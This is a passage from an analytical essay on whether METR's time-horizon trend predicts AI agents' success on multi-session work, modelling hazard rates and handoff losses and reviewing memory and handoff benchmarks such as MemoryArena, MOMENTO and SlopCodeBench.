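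The failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read are more relevant to memory. In 12 of 31 failed runs, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating actions that had already failed. OpenAI's later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although its failures were on harder tasks. Kwa and colleagues identify the ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons horizons have grown. Part of the trend therefore seems to come from agents making better use of the record of their own failures. An agent starting a new session has that record only if its notes include it.

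Human reviewers are also harder to satisfy than scoring programs. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. The maintainers of METR's repository also marked models' solutions to six internal issues by hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. On four of the issues, no model averaged more than 0.02. Those models were old, but in a separate comparison on SWE-bench, maintainers rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests, for reasons that included poor code quality and departures from a project's conventions. An agent can easily lose a convention in a handoff, and a reviewer who explained it in the first week will expect the agent to follow it in the second.

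METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train models for work where feedback is slow or success is unclear, such as choosing a research direction.

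A model that lacks the judgment to tell a useful evaluation from a useless one would fail even with its whole record in view. But when feedback is slow, the work requires memory as well as judgment. If an agent starts an experiment on Monday and the result arrives on Friday, the agent needs to know in Friday's session what it expected on Monday and why.

### A critic and some replies

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the online publication Transformer, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark is so flawed that almost nothing can be learned from it. None of the models in METR's early-2025 analysis succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating this as METR's main result. Witkin also objects to how METR measured the time humans take. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people in its staff's professional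 network, and paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest. Because METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than these contractors, Witkin concludes that the horizons exaggerate how much professional work an agent could replace.

The 30% figure is out of date. By February 2026 the best models could do nearly all the tasks in METR's expanded suite, so they must have been able to do most of the messier ones too. The objection behind the figure still applies, because even the messier tasks are self-contained and a program scores them.

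The evidence for Witkin's criticism of the human times is more mixed. Witkin expects the uncertainty in those times, which METR's confidence intervals leave out, to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals around the horizons widened by only 14%. Witkin also argues that specialists might finish the long tasks much faster but couldn't save much time on very short ones, and that correcting for this would lengthen the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people got the harder tasks, which would call for the opposite correction, and neither has the data to settle the question.

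Thomas Kwa, who led the original study with Ben West, considers much of the criticism a valid response to misreadings of the graph. He defends the long-run slope rather than any one model's horizon. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, so even an error in human times that grows with task length has a limited effect on the slope. If specialists could do the longest tasks five times faster and the shortest no faster, the range would shrink to about 11 doublings, and the doubling time would rise by about a fifth. The same error would matter more over the few doublings since 2025, and Kwa accepts that wrong times for long tasks could distort the recent acceleration.

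It is also unclear whether the trend holds outside software. In the AXRP interview, Rein calls it a legitimate concern that AI systems may be much worse in areas where developers have put in less effort, but argues that if the training methods are general, developers may find it fairly easy to apply them elsewhere. METR had already found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with longer or shorter horizons. Kwa estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam (2026) is less optimistic, and uses internal data from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that real research work is much messier than the benchmark.

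These replies are defenses of the trend as a measure of general progress and contain little about memory. Kwa comes closest, pointing out that METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve other people, so it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job unaided or only with a manager's regular feedback. None of the tasks includes several rounds of exchange with a person, so the benchmark has no equivalent of the clinic owner's remark on Monday.

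### When length would be a good stand-in

A stable relationship between a task's length and the extra difficulty of carrying information between sessions is enough for the forecast. Length doesn't have to match the need for memory in every task, because a horizon is already an average over tasks of very different difficulty.

METR's curve makes this more precise. In a single run, the odds of failure on a task of length t are (t/h)^β, where h is the agent's 50% horizon. Suppose that dividing the task into sessions multiplies these odds by a factor C, which is larger when a later session needs more that it cannot recover from the work. The multi-session horizon is the length at which the odds of failure equal one:

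C · (t/h)^β = 1, so t = h · C^(−1/β)

If C is 2 for tasks of every length and β is 0.6, the multi-session horizon is 31% of the single-run horizon, or about 13 hours when h is 40. As long as C stays at 2, both horizons have the same doubling time. Length would then predict the growth of success on multi-day work well, even though it would predict the level poorly.

Now suppose that longer tasks require more carrying, so that C is 1 for a one-hour task and rises by 23% with each doubling of length. Then C = t^0.3, with t in hours, and the multi-session horizon is h^(2/3). When h is 40 hours, the multi-session horizon is about 12 hours, almost the same as in the first case. When h is 200 hours, it is only 34 hours, compared with 63 in the first case. It takes one and a half times as long to double as the single-run horizon, or 5.4 months if the single-run horizon doubles every 3.6. These values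 of C are only illustrations, but they show that a single measurement of today's agents could fit both cases.

In a project like the translation, C probably grows slowly, if at all, because each week of work adds code and tests that record what the agent did. Large programs are also divided into modules, and a session working on one module needs to know little about the rest. A project like the clinic's accumulates remarks and rejected options every week, and the work itself records few of them. The length premise is therefore plausible for well-tested software but doubtful for work that depends on clients and colleagues.

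METR's tasks are mostly of the first kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* included few tasks that take several hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only six between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. If agents attempted every task in a single run with the whole record in view, C would be 1 for all of them, so even a much broader set of tasks would not show how C changes with length. Nguyen and Fithian's plot of difficulty against human time has the same limitation because it uses METR's runs.

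## How success compounds over linked sessions

When a scaffold divides a project into sessions, the project can fail because the agent goes wrong during the work or because a handoff loses something a later session needs. The way these two risks build up over a long project determines how demanding the handoff premise is. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that a run that has not yet failed will fail in the next unit of time. Time here means the hours a human expert would need, as in METR's measurements.

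### A constant hazard rate

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this as an explanation of METR's results. If T is an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

The horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, and in general doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This would happen if a task consisted of many small steps, each with the same independent chance of failure, and any failure ruined the whole task. A good fit to the data would therefore suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

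With a constant hazard rate, setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The ratios in METR's data are lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard rate would put the 80% horizon at 3.9 hours, but METR's fitted value was about 1.2 hours, a ratio of 0.10.

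Part of this gap comes from the fitting problems described earlier. After correcting for errors in the human times, METR put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 1 hour 16 minutes, which is 0.17 of its corrected 50% horizon. That ratio is still about half of what a constant hazard rate would give. Agents seem to fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than Ord's model predicts.

### A hazard rate that falls

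Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026 after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how parts wear out. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The shape parameter k determines how the hazard rate changes over time. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula is the same as before. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the first hours is less likely to fail in each hour that follows. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. They clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

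With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 T, close to the corrected figure for Opus 4.6. Success on long tasks also declines more slowly than under a constant hazard rate. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 20% of the time instead of 6%.

METR found that the Weibull curve predicted unseen results about as well as its own logistic curve, but the two differ greatly at high success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull fit is a twentieth of the logistic estimate, and that the data are not enough to tell which is right. This uncertainty matters for work split across sessions, because if ten sessions must all succeed, each needs a 93% success rate for the project to have an even chance of success.

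### A simple model of handoffs

The constant hazard rate gives the simplest way to add handoffs. Suppose that a task of L hours is divided into sessions of s hours, and that each handoff has a probability q of keeping everything the rest of the task needs. The handoff loss is then 1 − q. There are L/s sessions and one fewer handoffs, so the chance of success is

P = 2^(−L/T) · q^(L/s − 1)

This example uses assumed values. An agent with a horizon T of 40 hours works on a 40-hour task in ten four-hour sessions, and each of the nine handoffs succeeds with probability q = 0.95. If no handoff could fail, the agent would have a 50% chance of success. The chance that all nine handoffs succeed is 0.95^9, or 63%, so the whole task succeeds about 32% of the time. If a better model doubles T to 80 hours, success rises to 45%. With the same q, even an agent that never made a mistake during a session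 could not exceed 63%.

Setting P to one half and solving for L gives the multi-session horizon:

L = (ln 2 − ln q) / (ln 2/T − (ln q)/s)

For the agent in the example, this is about 25 hours. The effect of a larger T depends on how q and s change with it. The table gives the multi-session horizon in hours, starting from the same agent in every column.

| Single-run horizon T | q and s stay fixed | Sessions lengthen in proportion to T | Handoff loss halves with each doubling of T | Handoff loss halves with every second doubling of T |
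|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 35 | 49 | 48 | 41 |
| 160 | 43 | 99 | 94 | 67 |
| 320 | 50 | 198 | 187 | 107 |

If handoff reliability and session length don't change, the multi-session horizon levels off near s·ln 2/(−ln q), or about 54 hours here, as the single-run horizon T grows. The exact limit is one session higher, at 58 hours, because the first session needs no handoff. Once T passes 54 hours, handoffs cause more failures than the work itself. At METR's November rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, T would grow from 40 to 320 hours in about 11 months. The multi-session horizon would double only once in that time, and the 58-hour limit would keep it from doubling again.

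If sessions lengthen in proportion to T, the multi-session horizon stays at 62% of the single-run horizon. Halving the handoff loss whenever T doubles has almost the same effect, so the forecast holds in both cases.

If the loss falls more slowly than this, the multi-session horizon eventually grows more slowly too. For example, if the loss halves only with every second doubling of T, each doubling of T eventually adds about 41% to the multi-session horizon, whose doubling time approaches twice that of the single-run horizon. The slowdown is hard to detect at first because horizons measured today are often uncertain by a factor of two. After one doubling of T, the multi-session horizon is 41 hours, compared with 48 if the loss had halved.

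Reducing the loss at each handoff from 5% to 2.5% nearly doubles the limit, from 58 hours to about 114. Even an agent with a 400-hour horizon would have to keep the loss at each of 49 handoffs to about 0.7% to have a 50% chance of completing a 200-hour task in four-hour sessions.

The favourable result for longer sessions assumes that notes on a long session are as reliable as notes on a short one. That may well be wrong, because a 16-hour session produces more decisions and failed attempts to write down than a four-hour one. If the loss compounds with every hour of work that the notes have to cover, lengthening sessions helps much less, and the multi-session horizon at T = 160 would be 52 hours instead of 99.

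The formula can also underestimate success, because it assigns the same risk to every handoff. If an agent correctly records a client's rule on Monday in a file that every later session reads, most of the risk has passed by Tuesday. A project whose important facts all come early would therefore do better than the formula predicts. If the client added a new condition every day, however, each handoff would carry the full risk.

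### What a break does when the hazard rate falls

With a constant hazard rate, stopping and restarting lowers the chance of success only through the handoff loss. A falling hazard rate changes this, but how much depends on why the rate falls.

One possibility is that the agent becomes less likely to fail during a run as it learns its way around the code and discovers what doesn't work. If each new session begins without that understanding, the hazard rate returns to its high starting value. With k = 0.6, a task as long as the agent's horizon has a 50% chance of success in one run. If the task is split into ten equal sessions, each succeeds with probability 2^(−0.1^0.6), or 84%, and all ten succeed only about 17.5% of the time. This loss occurs even if the notes contain every fact, because the agent still loses its understanding of the work.

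It would also slow the growth of the multi-session horizon. If sessions have a fixed length s, resets are complete and nothing else is lost at handoffs, that horizon is s^(1−k) · T^k. For four-hour sessions and T = 40 hours, it is 16 hours. It grows by 52% each time T doubles, so its doubling time would be six months instead of 3.6. The agent would need a single-run horizon of about 186 hours to have a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour project in ten sessions. Notes that restored part of the understanding would reduce the penalty, and sessions that lengthened in proportion to T would restore the normal rate of growth.

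The other possibility is that the hazard rate only seems to fall because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose half of all 40-hour projects are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate, and the hazard rate is constant within each project. Overall success is 50%. On similar 80-hour projects, success is 81% for the easy half and 1% for the hard half, which averages 41%, far above the 25% that a single constant rate would predict. The risk appears to fall in the later hours because most of the runs still going are on easy projects. Dividing a project into sessions makes no difference here, because its hazard rate never changes.

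Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and a similar explanation may apply to people. Human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate predicts about 0.4%. They may have been better at correcting their errors, but the result could also come from combining data from people of different ability.

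Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's success curves cannot show whether hazard rates within a task are constant or rising. A mix of tasks with different constant hazard rates can produce any of METR's logistic curves with a slope β of 1 or less, including the fit for Opus 4.6, and so can a mix of tasks whose hazard rates rise. Hamilton's shape parameter of 0.6 is therefore only a lower limit on the value within individual tasks.

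Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard rate changes during a run. If the rate is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed at two one-hour tasks as at one two-hour task, because the total exposure to risk is the same. If the rate falls during a run, the agent is less likely to succeed at both short tasks than at the long one, because it goes through the risky opening twice. If the rate rises, the agent is more likely to succeed at both short tasks.

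Zhao applied this test to METR's public records of individual runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate. In METR's original suite, the estimates for all five of the most capable models indicated a rising rate, with 95% intervals that excluded a constant one. This held when Zhao compared only runs started at different times, which guards against faults shared by runs that METR launched together. In the newer suite, the result was the same for nine of the ten most capable models in the main analysis, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

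The test also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data cannot be used to check this, because none of its tasks comes in several lengths. If the assumption is wrong, Zhao's result may only mean that difficulty for AI rises faster than human time. Still, the result removes much of the reason to expect breaks to reset a falling hazard rate, because the evidence for that fall came from the success curves.

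If hazard rates rise within a run, breaks could help. With k = 1.5, dividing a task into ten sessions would raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, provided that whatever was increasing the risk stayed in the old session's record. A break would not remove an error already in the files.

### Correlated failures

The handoff formula also assumes that each part of a project succeeds or fails independently. In METR's results, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third, so failures are far from independent. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the remaining third, it would succeed on both of two attempts at the same task 42% of the time, compared with 25% if the attempts were independent. After a failure, a second attempt at the same task would succeed only 17% of the time.

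Task difficulty explains some of this agreement, but apparently not all of it. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for each task's difficulty and still included a correlation between runs, because a particular agent may be unusually good or bad at a particular task. Zhao also reports an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four runs of the same task to all succeed made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. Constant hazard rates would make it four times shorter.

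When outcomes within a project are correlated, success on short tasks is a misleading guide to success on the whole project. In the example with easy and hard projects, the agent would succeed on 89% of four-hour pieces drawn from both kinds. Multiplying that rate across ten pieces gives 32%, but the agent would complete 50% of the projects because the failures are concentrated in the hard half.

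Handoff losses are probably correlated too. A scaffold that never records rejected options will lose them at every handoff, which ruins some projects and doesn't affect others. If handoffs never lose anything important on 60% of projects, and keep what is needed only 87.5% of the time on the other 40%, the average is still 95%. But the multi-session horizon no longer levels off as T grows. Instead it settles at about a quarter of the single-run horizon and doubles along with it, because the unaffected projects are enough to keep overall success above one half.

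With the same mixture, however, the 80% multi-session horizon can never exceed about 25 hours. The forecast could therefore be correct for 50% success but wrong for the reliability an employer would want. Any average that combines well-tested code translations with systems for small clinics should be reported with how much the results vary.

### Errors that agents catch and repair

So far, this section has treated every error as fatal. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often that is true within a run, using 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, meaning a decision that was wrong on the evidence available and led away from a solution. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, and never detected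 the error in 38.5%.

Mistakes also came in clusters. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. The most common mistakes were invalid actions, but these mostly resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. This supports the idea that a single early error can cause a whole run to fail, but it also shows that agents recover often enough to affect how success compounds.

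If later sessions repaired 30% of handoff losses, q would effectively rise from 0.95 to 0.965. Success on the 40-hour task in the original example would rise from 32% to 36%, and the limit on the multi-session horizon would rise from 58 to about 82 hours. However, the 30% rate comes from mistakes within runs, and missing information may be harder to notice than a bad command. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment gave detailed feedback. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their errors but got less help from the environment and stayed stuck. A forgotten requirement usually produces no feedback, since the program still runs and the tests still pass.

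A small open model, Qwen3-8B, did worse in *ReflectPO* (2026), which tested it on two benchmarks of long exchanges with tools and used a larger model to judge each step. Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps and completely repaired 14.2% of the runs that contained errors. It is far weaker than current frontier agents, so these figures are more useful for showing that recovery should be measured separately than for estimating how often those agents recover.

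A fresh session may often miss an earlier session's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues gave six frontier models complete records of runs and asked them to find the first mistake in each. The best model located it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as the records got longer. A session that has only notes would have less to examine, although it could also test the finished work.

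A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on the annotations found mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. Using it to choose the best of several runs by the same agent raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%. Similar checking at each handoff could reduce the effective loss even if the notes did not improve.

### Fresh sessions and cluttered ones

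A break also removes the old record, whose contents may make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with a task whose steps were almost trivial. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models therefore only had to keep repeating these steps, without planning or using outside knowledge.

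If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, its 50% horizon is ln 0.5/ln p steps. A model that is right 99% of the time has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that is right 99.5% of the time has a horizon of 138. A small gain in accuracy on single steps can therefore double the horizon. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that horizons can keep growing exponentially even as gains on short tests shrink.

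In the experiment, p did not stay constant. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Long histories were one cause. To look for another, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate after long, correct histories, but histories full of mistakes still reduced their accuracy.

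Removing the old history reduced self-conditioning, which favours fresh sessions. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Agents today generally reason before they act, so clearing old errors from the history may help them less than it helped the models without reasoning. Clearing the history also cannot help if the agent has copied a wrong total into its notes.

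Other experiments show that shortening the record can reduce success. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older or smaller models on tasks such as keeping track of account balances. The models saw either the full history or only a recent window of it and a carried-forward state. As the number of steps increased, success fell more steeply with the shortened history. Mittal attributes this to the loss of the models' own earlier reasoning. Even with the full history, accuracy per step fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

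The content of the remaining text seems to matter more than its length. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B number each of 400 ledger records and flag any it had seen before. Without interference, the model never miscounted. When Serval altered one count in the history by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 trials. With an exact reminder of the true count before each later message, it returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 trials.

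The reminder is close to an ideal note, and it worked even when a block of irrelevant text came before every record, which normally made the model lose count. In a follow-up with 20 trials, the model miscounted in 15 without the reminder and in none with it. But a list of the records already seen made the model miscount in every trial, though it got somewhat better at spotting repeats. Adding to the notes is therefore not always safer, even if everything in them is true.

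Handoffs should work best when the state of the work is exact and compact. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model maintained such a state across 196 dependent tool calls to compute an MD5 hash, where one wrong bit makes the result wrong. Repeating the arithmetic and comparing the answers made individual steps more reliable. *LEAD* (2026) concludes from long algorithmic puzzles that dividing a task into parts is necessary for stable execution. In such tasks, the designer can specify in advance what the next part needs. Even Serval's reminder came from a program that already knew the correct count. An agent on a real project, however, has to work out for itself what belongs in the note.

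## Tests of agents whose later sessions depend on earlier ones

The handoff premise depends on the actual value of q, the chance that a handoff keeps everything the rest of the task needs, which the handoff formula took as given. In 2026, several research groups published tests in which an agent needs something from an earlier session to do a later one properly. Most report only overall success, which doesn't separate handoff loss from ordinary mistakes, but a few allow a rough estimate of q.

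### Recalling a fact and acting on it

Tests of an agent's memory usually consist of questions about a long stored conversation, as in the widely used LoCoMo and LongMemEval. In MemoryAgentBench, the model receives long texts a piece at a time before the questions, and in AgentLongBench the questions are about long records of tool use. In each case, the model only has to find a fact and state it.

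*DolphinBench* (2026), a benchmark from the memory company Mem0, uses the example of a team's messaging platform to distinguish tests of recall from tests of action. In a recall test, the agent is asked which platform the team uses, and the question reveals that a relevant fact exists. In a test of action, the agent is told to post an update in the team's channel, with no mention of platforms, so it has to realise that it needs to look something up. The best agent completed 70.67% of DolphinBench's tasks.

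In the clinic example, an agent with a note from Monday could answer a direct question about shared phone numbers. But nobody asks, so the agent has to make the connection itself.

Recall tests also leave out much of what happens to notes during a project. *Harness the Memory* (2026) rates benchmarks by whether the agent has to write to memory while it works, replace a fact when a newer value arrives, and use content from an earlier session. Some of MemoryAgentBench only partly meets the last condition, because it splits one long input into chunks instead of using separate sessions. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) goes beyond recall, with tasks in which agents use tools or produce documents. Of its 360 tasks, 303 require both facts about the user and knowledge of how to do the job. Many depend on sessions from months earlier, and longer gaps led to more fragmented or competing memories.

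### MemoryArena

MemoryArena is the broadest of the tests that require action. It has 701 tasks with about seven subtasks each, and every subtask is a separate session (He, Wang and colleagues, *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, February 2026). A memory system stores a record of each session when it ends and supplies what it has retrieved before the next one begins.

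In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products in order within a budget, and each has to be compatible with the earlier ones. For example, an agent that bought a compact soundbar in the second session needs an articulating wall mount in the third, because under the task's rules a low-profile mount doesn't suit a compact soundbar. The travel tasks start with one person's fixed itinerary. Five to eight more people then join one at a time, and they may ask to have dinner with someone who joined earlier or to stay in a hotel rated higher than that person's. These references form chains up to four links long, and only one solution satisfies all the requests.

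Each search task begins with a loose description of something to find, and each session adds a condition. He, Wang and colleagues removed any question that an agent could answer in a single interaction. For the formal reasoning tasks, experts took 40 mathematics papers and 20 physics papers and broke each central result into a series of smaller ones, so that later proofs rely on earlier results.

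Four models attempted the tasks with the full record of earlier sessions pasted in before each new session. He, Wang and colleagues then gave one of them, GPT-5-mini, nine kinds of external memory. Five were memory systems, such as Letta and Mem0, most of which condense the record into facts or lessons. The other four were retrieval systems, which search stored material for relevant passages. The table gives the percentage of whole tasks that agents completed.

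| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 30 | 9 |
| Full record, GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| Full record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 45 | 16 |
| Full record, Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 60 | 19 |
| Five memory systems, mean | 0 | 0 | 15 | 16 | 33 | 13 |
| Four retrieval systems, mean | 0 | 0 | 19 | 23 | 48 | 18 |
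| Best retrieval system | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |

Agents with this kind of memory score close to the maximum on LoCoMo. The gap between those scores and the bundle results is partly due to strict scoring, since one wrong purchase makes the whole bundle fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of its purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the bundles. If each of six purchases independently had a 79% chance of being correct, all six would be correct 24% of the time.

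But the low scores are poor evidence of handoff loss, because the agents with the full record lost nothing between sessions and still failed most tasks. On the travel tasks, such an agent met 48% of the constraints at the shallowest level of dependency and only 15% of those at the deepest. He, Wang and colleagues also tried something close to ideal notes, giving agents the correct results of all earlier subtasks and a short account of how to do the work. Success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics, from 6% to 11% in search, from 0 to 5% in travel, and from 1% to just under 3% in shopping. So most failures outside mathematics come from something other than missing notes, such as difficulty reasoning with many constraints at once.

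A later rerun suggests that memory products have done little to change this. In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their company's product in August with GPT-5-mini. It averaged 20.5%, compared with 13.6% for the full record, and no system completed a travel task. The retrieval system that averaged 20% in the original study averaged 13.5% in the rerun, which used smaller samples for travel and search, so a difference of a few points between memory systems is weak evidence that one is better.

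### Momento and out-of-date history

Notes can also cause errors when an agent trusts them too much. The benchmark *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, June 2026) tests this with 161 service tasks, such as bookings, orders and recommendations. A simulated customer returns after earlier sessions, sometimes with changed preferences or unfinished business. The assistant can search summaries of those sessions and use tools to look up the customer's current situation.

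An assistant succeeds only if it leaves the database in the right state, gives a satisfactory answer and calls the right tools in the right order. Each of the five models attempted every task three times:

| Model | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 75% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 74% | 39% |
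| Qwen 3.6 35B | 68% | 33% |

Gemma 4 31B always succeeded on 48% of the tasks, never succeeded on 22%, and had mixed results on the other 30%. Failures in work with a stored history are therefore correlated, as they are in METR's single runs.

The most common error was a missing tool call, usually one that would have checked a fact, such as a customer's membership status or benefits. Merin and colleagues infer that the models treated the history as current. For example, an assistant that reads about a membership in an old session may assume the customer still has it.

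This explanation is plausible but unproven, because models might skip the same checks with a new customer. The scoring counts a skipped check as a failure even if the membership had not changed and the booking was correct. But in a real project, an agent that never checks old notes will eventually act on one that is wrong. Anthropic's scaffold guards against this by testing the application at the start of each session, but there is no such test for a change in a customer's preference.

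### The same work handed over in different ways

The best evidence on handoff loss comes from experiments that keep the work the same and vary what the next session receives. The most recent, *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, October 2026), had six models continue work that GPT-5 had begun. In 739 tasks, the new model had to keep track of a conversation, avoid repeating operations on an order, or maintain a progress report on a coding job. It received either the full history, a structured set of notes, or the most recent part of the transcript. The notes and the recent transcript were equally long, so any difference in results between those two came from their content.

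The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the model met every requirement. The last column is the percentage with notes divided by the percentage with the full history, a rough estimate of q for a single handoff.

| Model | Recent transcript | Structured notes | Full history | Notes / full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1 | 50.2 | 52.1 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7 | 47.2 | 51.6 | 0.91 |
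| GPT-5.4 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 57.9 | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5 | 36.5 | 42.2 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0 | 47.2 | 55.3 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7 | 42.9 | 53.9 | 0.80 |

Good notes therefore recovered much of what the full history provided. But small differences in q matter over many handoffs. With four-hour sessions, the handoff formula gives a maximum multi-session horizon of about 30 hours at GPT-5.4's ratio and nearly 80 hours at Claude Sonnet 5's, however capable the model is within a session.

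These estimates could easily be wrong in either direction. Li and colleagues kept only tasks that require the history, which makes the loss larger than on ordinary work. GPT-4.1, an older model, wrote all the notes, and a current agent might do better. But the tasks are short and synthetic, and a week of real work produces far more that an agent might need to record. The coding tasks also require only a report, with no changes to files.

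In *Handoff Debt* (June 2026), KC and Budathoki interrupted agents during real software tasks. They used 75 issues from SWE-bench Verified that would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. An open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, started each issue, and they stopped it at up to three points: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 unfinished repositories. Three models then took over each repository with either the files alone or the files plus summary notes, structured notes or the complete log of the first agent's work.

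When Qwen took over from itself, it solved 46.4% with the files alone, 51.4% with summary notes and 52.5% with the log. Devstral, a smaller model, solved 34.3%, 43.6% and 49.2%. Only Devstral's gains from notes were statistically significant. Summary notes had a much clearer effect on effort, cutting the median number of steps by 30 to 46%.

These results fit the distinction between work that leaves a record in its files and work that doesn't. In a repository with tests, Qwen kept 88% of its success without any notes, as the translation project would suggest. Notes helped more when the first agent had seen a test fail and tried a fix. Added context then raised success by up to 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. The files at those points don't show what failed or why. The overall success rates also overstate what the agents accomplished, because 61 of the 181 repositories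 already contained a correct solution that the new agent only had to leave intact. Of the 110 repositories that still needed work, the models completed between 14% and 24% with the files alone and at most 28% with any kind of context.

A scaffold that drops old turns and relies on notes can outperform one that keeps more of those turns. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, April 2026) had agents run a simulated business with a permanent scratchpad, but showed them only their last 20 turns. It also tested four of the models with 30, 40 and 50 turns. Three did best at 30, and GPT-5.4 did best at 20.

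### Agents that extend their own code

People keep adding to software projects for years, and early design decisions can make later additions easy or hard. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first builds a program for searching Python files. Later stages add other languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that ties its first version too closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later.

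Each stage starts a new session, and only the working directory carries over. The agent sees the new requirements but not the earlier conversation or the tests used to score its work. This setup resembles KC and Budathoki's files-only condition, except that agents continue their own work, and a decision that seemed harmless can cause problems several sessions later.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, including those carried over from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages and all the new tests at 28.1%. Across the models, success on core tests, which cover behaviour the requirements state directly, fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem. The cost of each stage more than doubled.

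The code also got worse. Complexity became more concentrated in already complicated functions in 77% of runs, and the share of redundant code increased in 75.5%. The same measures rose more slowly in the histories of 473 open-source projects. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not slow the decline.

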